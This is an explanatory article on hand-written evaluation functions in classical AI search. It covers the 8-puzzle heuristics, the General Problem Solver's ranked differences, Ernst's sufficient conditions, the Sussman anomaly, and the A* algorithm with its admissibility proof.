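# Hand-written evaluation functions in goal-directed search, and the objectives they optimise

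## Goals, searches and evaluation functions

In artificial intelligence, search solves a problem by trying possible steps, looking at where they lead, and continuing from some of the results until one of them is a solution. Most interesting problems have far too many combinations of steps for a program to try them all, so the program needs a way to choose which ones to pursue. In classical search programs, a person wrote an evaluation function for this purpose, a rule that gives each situation a score. The score might count what is still wrong, estimate the distance left to the goal, or award points for the pieces in a chess position. "Hand-written" here means that a programmer chose the formula instead of having a program learn it from data.

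Hand-written evaluation functions are usually quick to compute but only roughly right. In some programs an inaccurate score mostly wastes time, while in others the program ends up with whatever scores best, even if nobody wanted it. Telling these cases apart requires distinguishing what the designer wanted, what the program checks before it stops, and what the score measures. A small sliding puzzle shows all three.

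### The 8-puzzle

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles in a 3 × 3 frame with one empty square. The only move is to slide an adjacent tile into the empty square. In *Heuristic Search*, a set of university lecture notes, Gao (2021) works through an example that starts with the board on the left and has the board on the right as its goal.

```
start        goal
5 3 _        1 2 3
8 7 6        4 5 6
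2 4 1        7 8 _
```

Each arrangement of the tiles is a **state**. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* requires a state to contain all the information needed to predict the effects of an action and to determine whether the goal has been reached. For the puzzle, the arrangement alone is enough, because the moves that led to it do not affect what can happen next. An **operator** is a permitted step that turns one state into another, here by sliding one tile. From the starting board, the only possible moves are sliding the 3 right or the 6 up. A **solution path** is a sequence of such steps from the start to a goal state. The **goal test** checks whether a state is a goal state, which for the 8-puzzle means comparing nine squares with the target.

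The goal test returns "no" both for a board one move from the end and for a board thirty moves from it. An **evaluation function** makes finer distinctions. Programmers have long used two simple ones for this puzzle. The misplaced-tile count is the number of tiles not on their home squares. The summed distance is the total number of squares the tiles would have to travel, horizontally and vertically, to reach their home squares if no other tile were in the way. Tile 4, in the middle of the bottom row, belongs one square up and one to the left, so it adds 1 to the count and 2 to the summed distance. Tile 1 is in the opposite corner from its home square, so it adds 1 to the count and 4 to the summed distance. Only tile 6 is on its home square. The whole board scores 7 on the misplaced-tile count and 16 on the summed distance. Lower is better on both, and the solved board scores zero.

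The difference between the two scores becomes clear after two moves. Sliding the 3 to the right puts it in place, so the count drops to 6 and the summed distance to 15. The program can then slide the 5 right, slide the 7 up, or put the 3 back. Moving the 5 or the 7 leaves the count at 6, so the count doesn't distinguish between them. The summed distance falls to 14 if the 5 moves and rises to 16 if the 7 moves.

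In the textbook *Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), Nilsson judged the misplaced-tile count a poor estimate of a board's difficulty. He thought the summed distance was better but still too coarse, because it does not reflect how hard it is to exchange two neighbouring tiles. In an extreme case, someone lifts the 7 and the 8 out of a solved puzzle and puts each back in the other's place. Both measures then give 2, which suggests that the board is nearly solved, but no sequence of slides can solve it. Doran and Michie (1966) pointed out in *Experiments with the Graph Traverser program* that half of all the ways of setting up the puzzle are insoluble, because the start has to be an even permutation of the goal, meaning one that an even number of swaps would produce. Exchanging the 7 and the 8 is a single swap, so the resulting permutation is odd.

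### A generator and a test

A search program should have both a test and a score because the test lets it recognise a solution but doesn't help it find one. This follows from the account of problems in Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. In their view, to state a problem is to designate a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and to solve it is to generate a candidate that passes the test. They offered this as a reply to Plato's *Meno*, in which Meno asks how anyone can inquire into what he does not know, and how he would recognise it if he found it.

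A proposed solution to the equation *ax + b = cx + d* is easy to test by substituting it for *x* and checking whether the two sides are equal. A simple generator could produce numbers one after another and test each one. A better generator subtracts *cx* from both sides, then *b*, then divides by *a − c*, and reaches the answer without trying any wrong values. Much of the knowledge needed to solve the equation is now in the generator, which makes only changes that preserve the solution and chooses each change to remove some difference between the current expression and the form "*x* = a number". This is a simple case of means-ends analysis, the method used by the General Problem Solver.

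In chess, the test for a win, checkmate, is simple, but nobody knows a generator that produces only winning moves. Players and programs therefore generate ordinary legal moves and judge them by what Newell and Simon call "approximate, and often erroneous, measures" of whether a line leads towards a win. An evaluation function is one such measure. A program needs it because the search may reach checkmate too late or not at all, and the program has to decide in the meantime which lines to explore.

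A score can help only if the problem has some pattern that the score can reflect. Newell and Simon considered a space in which solutions are scattered at random, so that no order of search would do better than any other except by luck. The summed distance is useful in the 8-puzzle because boards with low totals tend to be closer to the goal.

In the search procedures that Gao describes, one line selects a path from the list of those waiting to be explored and another tests whether the state at its end is a goal, so a programmer can change the selection rule without changing the test. Doran and Michie built their Graph Traverser, a general program for problems of this type, in much the same way. The user wrote one procedure to list a state's neighbours and another to evaluate the state, and supplied the goal separately.

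### How searches use a score

**Hill climbing** is the simplest method. The program scores every state one step from the current one, moves to the best, and discards the others. It stops when no neighbour scores better than the current state. This takes hardly any memory, but a bad early choice is hard to repair because the program has kept no other states to return to.

**Best-first search** keeps a list of the states it has generated but not yet explored. At each step it explores the state with the best score and adds that state's neighbours to the list. If a promising branch begins to score badly, the search returns to an older one. When it reaches the goal, it traces the path back to the start. The greedy version ranks states only by their estimated distance to the goal, while A\* adds the distance already travelled from the start.

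**Depth-limited game search** is used for games that have an opponent and are too long to search to the end. The program looks ahead a fixed number of moves, scores the positions at that depth, and passes the scores back up the tree of moves, assuming each side picks what is best for itself (the minimax rule). It plays the move with the best resulting value, then repeats the procedure after the opponent replies. Newell and Simon observed that search here evaluates the moves currently available, whereas in the puzzle it constructs a solution.

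### Intended goal, goal test and evaluation function

The **intended goal** is what the designer wants the search to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The **goal test** is the part of that goal that the program checks. The **evaluation function** is a formula for ranking states, most of which do not pass the test. The goal test may fail to capture the intended goal, and the evaluation function may be a poor guide to states that pass the test.

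The *specification gap* is the difference between the intended goal and the goal test. Even the 8-puzzle has one. Doran and Michie called a solution "elegant" if its path was short and "economical" if the program found it with little searching, and they designed the Graph Traverser for economy. The goal test checked only the final board, so somebody who wanted the shortest solution could receive a long one that passed. The gap is easy to close in a puzzle. Honavar (2014), in *Goal-Based Agents*, notes that a goal test has to capture what it means to have achieved the goal, which is rather straightforward in chess but less obvious in other domains. For example, if a school wants a workable timetable and the program checks only that no teacher is in two rooms at once, it can accept a timetable that leaves some class no time for lunch.

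The *scoring gap* arises when a state scores well on the evaluation function but is still far from passing the goal test. Doran and Michie encountered this when they moved on to the fifteen-puzzle, the 4 × 4 version of the game. After 90 moves, the program had reached a board on which every tile was within two moves of home except tile 3, which was five moves away and blocked by tiles that were roughly in place. Other boards, with neighbouring tiles in reversed order, also looked close to solution, but solving them would have meant undoing much of the order that the search had built.

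To improve the formula, Doran and Michie added a penalty for each reversed pair and a term for the distance between the empty square and the stranded tiles. They then tried 27 combinations of weights on ten starting boards. With the best combination, the program solved six of the ten within a single search tree, and with some others it solved none. This is fairly typical of how people write evaluation functions by hand. They watch the search go wrong, guess which feature of the state the formula is missing, and add a term. Adding terms can narrow the scoring gap but not the specification gap, because the goal test has not changed.

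### Guide and stand-in

An evaluation function acts as a **guide** when it orders the search while a separate goal test decides what the program accepts. In best-first search on the 8-puzzle, for example, the summed distance affects which boards the program looks at and in what order, but a board with a total of 2 is not a solution, even if it has the lowest total on the list.

Doran and Michie's experiments show that an evaluation function can change both the effort a search takes and the route it finds, even when the goal stays the same. They called a function "infallible", "useless" or "worse than useless" according to whether its ranking of states had a perfect, zero or negative correlation with their true distances from the goal. A constant score is useless in this sense. With it, the Graph Traverser searched outwards from the start one step at a time, and would find the shortest path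 only after an enormous amount of work. Doran and Michie also took twelve of the hardest 8-puzzle boards, each thirty moves from the goal, and compared the summed distance alone with a formula that also penalised tiles not followed by their proper successors around the edge of the frame. The length of the shortest solution divided by the number of boards explored, one measure of success, averaged 10.9 per cent for the summed distance and 46.7 per cent when the order of the tiles was heavily weighted. The paths found were also closer to the shortest possible, whose length averaged 52.7 per cent of the length found in the first case and 72.0 per cent in the second. A designer who cares about the route therefore has to consider how the evaluation function affects it.

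An evaluation function acts as a **stand-in** when the search reaches no goal test, so the function's score decides what the program chooses. Suppose a chess program looks four moves ahead and finds no checkmate on any line. It counts the pieces at the end of each line and plays the move that leads to the best count. If that move wins a rook but allows the opponent to checkmate on the sixth move, the program will not detect the mate before playing it. If a line does reach checkmate within the four moves, the goal test applies to that line, and the piece count stands in only on the others.

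Whether an evaluation function acts as a guide or as a stand-in for the goal therefore depends on how the search ends, and the same formula can do both in one run. The Graph Traverser had limited memory. If its search tree filled up before it found the goal, the program picked the unexplored state with the best score, printed the path to it, erased the tree and began again from there. The score had guided the search until then, but it stood in for the goal in that decision, because the program discarded the alternatives and committed to a state that had passed no test.

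**Search pressure** also affects how closely the choice reflects the score. It is how strongly a search selects for a good score, measured by the number of candidates it compares or the depth to which it looks. (For a distance estimate, a good score is a low one.) The number of candidates rises steeply with depth. If every position leads to *B* others, looking *D* steps ahead gives *B^D* lines, so with ten choices at each step, two steps produce a hundred lines and six produce a million. Newell and Simon gave similar figures for chess in their day, when grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred branches and some programs explored a million or more. Looking deeper was usually justified on the grounds that evaluations at the end of a longer line should be more accurate, but a larger search also meets more of the formula's mistakes. If a formula badly overrates one position in ten thousand,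 a search that compares a hundred positions will probably meet none of these errors, while a search that compares a million will meet about a hundred and, if it simply takes the top score, is likely to choose one.

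## Reducing differences: the General Problem Solver

The General Problem Solver (GPS) compared the current state with the desired one, picked a difference between them, and looked for an operator that could remove it. It did not give states numerical scores. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the first version in 1957 at the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology. In *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) illustrated this everyday kind of reasoning with a parent who has to take a child to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car changes distance. Each obstacle then becomes a smaller problem of the same kind. The car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent has to telephone the shop to ask for one.

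This is means-ends analysis. It assumes that some differences are harder to remove than others, so removing a hard one is worthwhile even if easier ones appear in its place. GPS therefore needed a ranked list of differences, which a person wrote. The list guided the search, as the summed distance does in the 8-puzzle. Summing lets several slightly misplaced tiles outweigh one badly misplaced tile, but under GPS's ranking a hard difference outweighs any number of easy ones.

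Newell and colleagues built GPS to imitate human problem solving as well as to solve problems. They had asked college sophomores to think aloud while working on logic exercises, and they wanted the program to reproduce what the students said and wrote as closely as possible. A short proof by a route that no student would take was therefore a poor result, although it would have passed the program's own goal test.

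### Three types of goal

In GPS, a state is an "object", and every task the program sets up, from the whole problem to the smallest step, is a "goal". GPS has three types of goal, each with its own method.

The aim of a *transform* goal is to find a way to turn object *a* into object *b*. The program compares the two objects and sets up a goal to reduce the most important difference it finds. If this produces a new object *c*, the program sets up another transform goal, to turn *c* into *b*.

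A *reduce* goal requires changing *a* to remove a particular difference. The program looks up that difference in a **table of connections**, which lists the operators relevant to each difference, and sets up a goal to apply the first operator it finds.

An *apply* goal requires operator *q* to act on object *a*. Every logic operator has an input form, a pattern that an object must fit. The program sets up a transform goal from *a* to this input form. If the two match, the program produces the new object. If they don't, it treats the mismatch as another difference to reduce, and the cycle starts again one level down.

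The three methods do not guarantee that this cycle ends, so GPS evaluates each goal before attempting it and drops those that look unpromising. In the most important check, it rejects a subgoal if the subgoal's own difference is no easier to reduce than the difference it is meant to help remove.

For symbolic logic, Newell and colleagues supplied twelve operators, all of them rules for rewriting expressions. In their notation the dot means "and", v means "or", ⊃ means "if … then", and a minus sign means "not". Two minus signs cancel. Five of the rules are enough to follow most of what comes next:

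```
R1   A v B  →  B v A           A . B  →  B . A
R5   A v B  ↔  -(-A . -B)
R6   A ⊃ B  ↔  -A v B
R7   A v (B . C)  ↔  (A v B) . (A v C)
R8   A . B  →  A               A . B  →  B
```

They also supplied the differences, ranked from hardest to easiest:

| Rank | Difference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A variable is missing | P v P needs a Q to become P v Q |
| 2 | There is a surplus variable | P ⊃ R has to lose its P to become R |
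| 3 | A variable occurs too few times | P . Q needs another Q to become (P . Q) ⊃ Q |
| 4 | A variable occurs too many times | P v P has one P too many to be P |
| 5 | The signs differ | Q and -Q |
| 6 | The connectives differ | P ⊃ Q and P v Q |
| 7 | The grouping differs | P v (Q v R) and (P v Q) v R |
| 8 | The positions differ | P ⊃ (Q v R) and (Q v R) ⊃ P |

Any difference between whole expressions ranks above any difference between their parts. The programmers also supplied the table of connections, although they thought a program could easily work it out. Rule R1, for example, has A and B in opposite orders on its two sides, so it must be relevant to differences of position.

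### A proof in sixteen goals

The 1959 paper works through a short exercise in which GPS must turn L1, R . (-P ⊃ Q), into L0, (Q v P) . R. This is goal 1, a transform goal.

Matching L1 against L0 shows a difference of position, because R is at the left end of L1 and the right end of L0. Goal 2 is to reduce that difference, and the table lists R1 for it. Goal 3 is to apply R1 to L1, and goal 4 is to transform L1 into the rule's input form, A . B. L1 already has that form, with R as A and (-P ⊃ Q) as B. Swapping them gives L2, (-P ⊃ Q) . R.

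Goal 5 is to transform L2 into L0. R is now in the correct place, and the most important remaining difference is in the left part, where L2 has ⊃ and L0 has v. Goal 6 is to reduce this difference in connective. The first relevant operator in the table is R5, so goal 7 is to apply R5 to the left part of L2, and goal 8 is to transform that part into R5's input form. The input form has v as its connective and the left part still has ⊃, so goal 9 would be to reduce a difference in connective in the left part of L2.

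That was already the task in goal 6. The new difference is no easier than the old one, so the program rejects goal 9. Without this rule, it would have looked in the table for an operator that changes connectives, found R5 first again, and set up the same goals endlessly.

After the rejection, the program returns to goal 6 and takes the second operator in the table, R6. Goal 10 is to apply R6, and goal 11 is to match its input form, A ⊃ B. The match succeeds with -P as A and Q as B. The output is --P v Q. The two minus signs cancel, so the new expression, L3, is (P v Q) . R. Goal 12 is to transform L3 into L0. Only the order of P and Q is wrong, so in goals 13 to 15 the program applies R1 to the left part. The result, L4, is (Q v P) . R. In goal 16 the program compares L4 with L0 and finds them identical.

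```
L1   R . (-P ⊃ Q)      given
L2   (-P ⊃ Q) . R      R1 on the whole expression
L3   (P v Q) . R       R6 on the left part
L4   (Q v P) . R       R1 on the left part
```

The ranking determined which difference GPS worked on and which subgoal it dropped, but GPS accepted L4 only because L4 matched L0 symbol for symbol. A bad ranking therefore could not have made the program accept a wrong expression. Besides wasting effort, though, it could have made the program miss the right one, since a subgoal that looks too hard may be the only route to the solution.

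### A deletion that leads nowhere

*GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (Newell and Simon, 1961) includes a less successful stretch of search. The task was to turn L1, (R ⊃ -P) . (-R ⊃ Q), into L0, -(-Q . P).

L1 contains an R and L0 does not, so the program tried to delete R. The table listed R8 for this, a rule that keeps one side of an "and" and discards the other. Keeping the left side gave L2, R ⊃ -P, which deleted one R but left the other and lost the only Q. L0 has a Q, so the next subgoal was to add one. In the 1959 ranking, a missing variable is a harder difference than a surplus one, so the program rejected the subgoal. It went back, applied R8 again and kept the right side, which gave L3, -R ⊃ Q. Now P was missing, and for the same reason the program rejected the subgoal of adding it.

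One of the twelve rules, R9, can add variables. It turns any expression A into A v X, where X can be anything, so the program had an operator that could restore the Q, but the ranking kept it from being tried. The rejection was sound for L2 alone. When R and Q are false and P is true, L2 is true and L0 is false, so no sequence of valid steps leads from L2 to L0. L3 alone is not enough either, since it is true and L0 is false when R and P are true and Q is false.

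But L2 and L3 together are enough to derive L0. Rule R2 turns A ⊃ B into -B ⊃ -A, so it rewrites L2 as P ⊃ -R. Rule R12 joins two implications that share a middle term, so it combines P ⊃ -R and -R ⊃ Q into P ⊃ Q. R6 then gives -P v Q, R5 gives -(P . -Q), and R1 swaps the two parts to give L0. Both deletions are steps in this proof, but GPS abandoned them because it compared each resulting expression with the goal separately, and each was missing a variable. GPS had a method of searching its existing expressions for a second input to rules like R12, but here it rejected L2 and L3 first.

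The program next tried R7, which can gather two occurrences of a variable into one. To use R7 from right to left, it needed a v in both halves of L1. It changed the left half with R6, which gave L4, (-R v -P) . (-R ⊃ Q), and then the right half, which gave L5, (-R v -P) . (R v Q). R7 also requires the same term at the front of both halves, and L5 has -R in one and R in the other. To change the sign, the program applied R6 to the right half again, which turned R v Q back into -R ⊃ Q. It stored the result as L6 without detecting that it was identical to L4, and set up the goal of applying R7 to L6. Again it needed a v in the right half, the change it had made two steps earlier. It rejected that subgoal and, with no other operators to try, backed out through the whole chain.

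The rejection rule stopped the loop only after the program had recreated the expression and started work on it. Comparing each new expression with the earlier ones would have stopped it sooner. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) lists tests for identical objects among the routines that a user supplies for each subject, and tests for identical goals as part of the program itself. These checks address repetition, but not the first failure, in which the operator for removing an easier difference introduced a harder one.

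### Ernst's conditions

Several years later George Ernst, who had worked on GPS with Newell, asked which problems the method is bound to solve. Ernst (1969), in *Sufficient conditions for the success of GPS*, gave an answer that depends on how the ranking of differences fits the operators. In outline, the conditions are these:

1. Every difference has at least one relevant operator that removes it.
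2. The operators relevant to a difference do not bring back any harder difference.
3. If an operator cannot yet apply, only differences easier than the one it is meant to remove stand in the way, and the program can remove them.

The table of connections can list the differences down the side from hardest to easiest and the operators for each difference along the top in the same order, with a mark wherever an operator affects a difference. If the second condition holds, operators for easier differences do not affect harder ones, so every cell above the diagonal is empty and the table is "triangular". An operator for a hard difference may still disturb easier ones, which puts marks below the diagonal, but this is harmless because the program deals with the easier differences afterwards.

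The argument that such a ranking leads to success starts with the easiest difference. Only easier differences can block the operators for a given difference, so nothing blocks those for the easiest, and the program can always remove it. Only the easiest difference can block the operators for the second easiest, and the program can already remove that. The same reasoning applies to each harder difference in turn. When the program removes the hardest difference first, nothing it does later brings that difference back, so it reaches the goal in one pass down the list. The rejection rule never blocks a subgoal the program needs, because each such subgoal concerns an easier difference than the one it helps remove.

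The logic environment does not meet these conditions. R8 is an operator for deleting a surplus variable, but it can also remove a variable that the goal requires, as it did when the program lost its Q. A missing variable ranks higher than a surplus one, so R8's mark in the top row is above the diagonal. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so GPS could still prove theorems in this environment, as the sixteen-goal example shows, but a user whose table is not triangular has no guarantee of success.

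### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi meets the conditions if the user ranks the discs properly. The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of discs of different sizes on one of them. The player must move the stack to another peg, taking one disc at a time from the top of a pile and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Suppose three discs, numbered from smallest to largest, start on peg A and must move to peg C. There are three possible differences, one for each disc that could be on the wrong peg.

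A disc can move only if no smaller disc is on the peg it leaves or on the peg it goes to. To move disc 3 from A to C, therefore, discs 1 and 2 must both be on B. Moving disc 2 requires disc 1 to be out of the way, and disc 1 can always move. With the largest disc ranked hardest, the table looks like this:

| Difference | Move disc 3 | Move disc 2 | Move disc 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc 3 on the wrong peg | changes it | – | – |
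| Disc 2 on the wrong peg | may need it changed first | changes it | – |
| Disc 1 on the wrong peg | may need it changed first | may need it changed first | changes it |

Nothing appears above the diagonal. Means-ends analysis starts with the hardest difference, the position of disc 3, and sets up a goal to move disc 3 to C. That move requires discs 1 and 2 to be on B, and the harder of these two differences is the position of disc 2. Moving disc 2 to B requires disc 1 to be on C. The program can move disc 1 there immediately, and this is its first actual move. It then moves disc 2 to B, disc 1 from C to B, and disc 3 to C, where it stays. Disc 2 now has to go from B to C, so the program moves disc 1 to A, disc 2 to C, and disc 1 to C. It solves the puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible, without a wrong turn.

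With the opposite ranking, in which the smallest disc is considered the hardest, GPS gets stuck after one move. It moves disc 1 straight to C, its final peg, and turns to disc 2. Disc 2 cannot go to C while disc 1 is there, so the program sets up a subgoal of moving disc 1 to B. But a difference in disc 1 now ranks above a difference in disc 2, so the program rejects the subgoal. It can't move disc 2 to B first either, because that subgoal would concern the same disc as the goal it serves and would be no easier. GPS can no longer solve the puzzle, although the operators and the goal test are the same and only the ranking of the three discs has changed.

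### Subgoals that undo each other

In some problems, no ranking of the obvious differences works. The best-known example, now called the Sussman anomaly, is a three-block task that Gerald Sussman discussed in his 1973 MIT thesis on HACKER, a program that wrote plans for stacking blocks and repaired them when they failed. Block C stands on A, and B stands beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A program can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

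```
start           wanted

                  A
  C               B
  A  B            C
```

The task consists of two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C", so there are two differences and two ways to rank them.

If the program first tries to put A on B, it has to clear A by moving C to the table. Once A is on B, it has to take A off again to clear B before it can put B on C. If the program starts by putting B on C, it can make the move at once, since nothing is on either block. But A is now at the bottom of a pile of three, and clearing it means taking B off C, which undoes the first subgoal.

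The shortest solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. It starts work on "A on B", completes "B on C", and then returns to complete "A on B". A program that finishes each subgoal before it begins the next cannot find this sequence. If it is not allowed to undo a finished subgoal, it gets stuck after two moves when it starts with "A on B", and after one move when it starts with "B on C". If it is allowed to undo and redo its work, it reaches the goal in five moves when it starts with "A on B" and in seven when it starts with "B on C".

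The two differences cause the problem, and adding a third fixes it. Suppose the user adds "C is not on the table" and ranks it hardest, followed by "B is not on C" and then "A is not on B". The program puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. This ranking follows the same principle as largest-disc-first, since a tower has to be built from the bottom and moves higher up do not disturb the blocks below. The task statement does not mention the table, so someone has to recognise that C's position matters and add it to the list.

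The 8-puzzle has interactions of the same kind. Suppose the differences are the misplaced tiles, ranked in numerical order with tile 1 hardest. Tiles 1 and 2 are home in the top row, and some tile other than 3 occupies the top right corner, where 3 belongs. The 2 is on one of the corner's two neighbouring squares, so the tile in the corner can only slide down. The only next move that leaves the 2 in place is to slide the same tile back up. The program therefore can't bring in the 3 without moving the 2 from its home square. People who solve the puzzle by hand usually avoid this problem by bringing the 2 and the 3 into the row together, which in effect replaces two differences with one.

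### What GPS solved, and what people supplied

The General Problem Solver was called general because it separated its methods from the subject they were applied to. The 1959 program contained the three types of goal and their methods, while the user supplied the objects, operators and differences for each subject. Newell and colleagues showed that the same methods could be applied to trigonometry as well as logic. To prove that (tan + cot) sin cos = 1, GPS used 33 goals and subgoals. The user supplied new operators for algebra and trigonometry but kept most of the differences from logic, in the same order. Differences of grouping and position were no longer needed because ordinary algebraic notation handles them automatically.

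GPS also had a second method, planning, which ignored the easier differences. It replaced each expression with an abstract one that left out signs, connectives and the order of the parts. Rules R1, R2, R5 and R6 then change nothing, and R8 becomes "from (AB), get A". The program could look for a solution in this smaller space and use it as a plan for the full problem. Planning relies on the ranking even more than the ordinary method does, since it assumes that the omitted details will be easy to fix later.

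Newell's guide indicates how much the user had to provide by 1963. The core of GPS-2-2 took up about 4,700 words of memory. The material for logic took another 2,100, and that for missionaries and cannibals, a river-crossing puzzle, took about 900. To add a new subject, a user filled eighteen labelled places with routines and lists. The first held the ordering of the differences, and others held the operators, the table of connections and a routine for comparing two objects. The core referred only to objects, operators and differences in the abstract, so any insight into what makes a particular puzzle hard had to come from the user.

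Ernst and Newell then rebuilt the program to accept a wider range of tasks. Ernst and Newell (1967), in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, took up the question of how one program could represent such different problems, and the fullest account is their book *GPS* (1969), which grew out of a thesis at Carnegie in 1966. They gave the program eleven tasks:

- missionaries and cannibals
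- a father and two sons who have to cross a river
- the Tower of Hanoi
- a monkey that has to reach some bananas
- a puzzle about turning over three coins
- measuring out water with two jugs
- symbolic integration
- proving a theorem in the predicate calculus
- parsing a sentence
- continuing a series of letters
- the bridges of Königsberg

GPS solved the first ten tasks. The last requires a walk that crosses each of seven bridges exactly once, which is impossible, so GPS could not find one. The tasks were small, and most are easy for people, but they showed that GPS could solve a remarkable range of problems by the standards of the 1960s.

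The user supplied the difference ordering for each task. Some orderings are easy to write. For the monkey, who has to push a box under the bananas and climb on it, a ranking that works puts what the monkey is holding first, the position of the box second and the position of the monkey last. Reaching the bananas depends on where the box is, pushing the box depends on where the monkey is, and walking depends on nothing. Pushing the box also moves the monkey, but that only changes a difference that is easier to reduce. Anyone who can write this ranking has already seen the outline of the solution. Likewise, in the Tower of Hanoi, "largest disc first" contains most of what a person needs to know to solve the puzzle with any number of discs.

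A good part of the intelligence in these solutions can fairly be credited to the people who ranked the differences, but GPS contributed too. The ranking for the Tower of Hanoi does not mention any particular move, and GPS used it to find a correct sequence of moves. In logic, one ranking worked for many theorems, including ones that nobody had in mind when writing it.

Ernst's conditions also suggested a way for a program to rank the differences itself, because it can check a proposed ranking against the operators before it starts to search. Banerji and Ernst (1977), in *A Theory for the Complete Mechanization of a GPS-Type Problem Solver*, worked towards a solver that would need no hand-written differences, and Ernst and Michael Goldstein continued this work in a 1982 paper on discovering problem-solving strategies by machine. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, three discs allow six rankings.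 Moving disc 3, the largest, can require moving discs 1 and 2 first, and moving disc 2 can require moving disc 1 first. Only the ranking from largest to smallest passes the check, because each of the other five places some disc above a larger one that it can block.

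## Estimating the distance to the goal

GPS's ranking determined which difference to work on first, but it didn't measure how much work was left. A **heuristic** *h(s)* is an evaluation function that estimates the cost remaining between state *s* and a goal. If every slide in the 8-puzzle has a cost of 1, the summed distance is a heuristic. Because the estimate is in the same units as the cost of a step, a program can add it to the cost of the path so far and compare states on different routes.

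Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, built the A\* algorithm on this sum. Mathematical methods of the time guaranteed a minimum-cost path but put less emphasis on reducing computation. AI programs reduced computation by using knowledge of the particular problem, but generally lost the guarantee. Hart and colleagues wanted to use such knowledge and keep the guarantee. In their road-map example, the straight-line distance from a city to the destination can serve as *h* because no road between the two is shorter.

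### How A\* orders the search

A\* gives each state the score *f(s) = g(s) + h(s)*, where *g(s)* is the cost of the cheapest path from the start to *s* that the program has found so far. Like other best-first searches, it keeps a list of unexplored states, called the open list, which at first holds only the start. It repeats these steps:

1. Take the open state with the lowest *f*. In a tie, take a goal state if there is one.
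2. If this state passes the goal test, stop and trace the path back to the start.
3. Otherwise, generate its neighbours, calculate *f* for each, and add them to the list. If this gives a cheaper route to a state the program has already explored, put that state back on the list.

The program tests whether a state is a goal when it takes the state off the list, not when it first generates it. A goal can therefore stay on the list while the program explores routes that might be shorter.

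On the 8-puzzle board from the first section, the summed distance is 16, so the starting board has *f* = 0 + 16 = 16. Sliding the 3 right gives 1 + 15 = 16. Sliding the 6 up moves it off its home square and gives 1 + 17 = 18. Each move that brings a tile closer to home leaves *f* unchanged, and each move that takes a tile further away raises *f* by 2. A\* therefore first explores boards it can reach without moving any tile away from home, then boards that need one move away from home, and so on.

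### Why the first path is the cheapest

A heuristic is **admissible** if it never overestimates the true remaining cost. The summed distance is admissible because each slide moves one tile by one square, so a board with a total of 16 needs at least 16 slides. Hart and colleagues proved that A\* with an admissible heuristic returns a lowest-cost path if a path exists and every step costs at least some fixed positive amount.

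Their proof considers the three ways A\* could fail. It could stop at a state that is not a goal, but step 2 rules this out for any *h*. It could also return a suboptimal path or run forever, and the proof needs *h* to be admissible to rule out these two failures.

Let *C* be the cost of a cheapest path. Until A\* stops, the open list always contains a state *n* that lies on this path and that A\* has reached at the lowest possible cost. To find *n*, follow the path from the start to the last explored state that A\* reached as cheaply as possible. When A\* explored that state, it also generated the next one on the path at the lowest possible cost. This next state is *n*, and it must still be open, since otherwise it would have been the last explored state. (Before A\* has explored anything, *n* is the start itself.)

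If *d(n)* is the true remaining cost from *n*, then *g(n) + d(n) = C*. An admissible *h(n)* is at most *d(n)*, so *f(n)* is at most *C*. A goal that A\* has reached by a higher-cost path has an *f* greater than *C*. A\* takes the lowest *f* first, so it explores *n* before it accepts the higher-cost path.

The same argument shows that A\* cannot run forever. Every step has at least a fixed positive cost, so any state beyond a certain number of steps from the start has an *f* greater than *C*, and A\* always expands *n* before it. The search therefore stays within that number of steps, where it can explore each state only a limited number of times.

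Many admissible heuristics are also **consistent**, which means that *h* is zero at goals and never drops by more than the cost of a step when the program takes that step. Consistency implies admissibility. Along any path to a goal, *h* falls by no more than the path costs and ends at zero, so it cannot have started above the cost of the path. Consistency also saves work, because A\* never has to put an explored state back on the list. (It makes the step cost plus the change in *h* non-negative as well, so this sum can serve as a new cost for the step.)

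Hart and colleagues illustrated inconsistency with a road map on which *h* is the straight-line distance for odd-numbered cities and 1 for even-numbered ones. The start has an estimate of 8, but a city 6 units away has an estimate of 1. The program therefore gives the route through that city a score of 7, although the estimate at the start already implied that no route could be shorter than 8 units.

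Hart and colleagues showed that when the heuristic is consistent, any algorithm that guarantees a cheapest path from the same information must explore every state that A\* does, apart from some ties. If it skipped a state whose estimated total path cost *f* was below the cheapest path's cost *C*, it could not rule out a cheaper path through that state.

### When the estimate is too high

A graph with two routes is enough to show the damage an overestimate can do:

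```
S --1-- A --1-- G      total cost 2
S --1-- B --2-- G      total cost 3
```

Suppose *h(A)* = 4 and *h(B)* = 1. The true remaining costs are 1 from A and 2 from B, so the estimate for A is 3 too high. A\* explores S and gives A a score of 1 + 4 = 5 and B a score of 1 + 1 = 2. It then explores B and reaches G at a cost of 3. The open list now holds A with a score of 5 and G with a score of 3, so A\* selects G and returns the path of cost 3 without exploring A, although the path through A costs only 2.

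With a smaller error, A\* would still have found the cheaper path. If *h(A)* were 1.9, A would score 2.9 and A\* would explore it before accepting G at 3. In this graph, an overestimate at A matters only when it is at least as large as the difference in cost between the two routes. The errors must also be uneven to mislead the search. If both estimates were 3 too high, at 4 and 5, A would score 5 and B would score 6, and A\* would find the cheaper path.

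The proof above also limits how much an overestimate can cost. It used admissibility only to show that *f(n)* is at most *C*, where *n* is the open state on the cheapest path. If *h* is too high by at most ε, the limit rises to *C* + ε, and so does the cost of any path that A\* can return:

```
f(n) = g(n) + h(n)  ≤  g(n) + d(n) + ε  =  C + ε
```

In the example, ε is 3 and *C* is 2, so the path could have cost up to 5. It actually cost 3.

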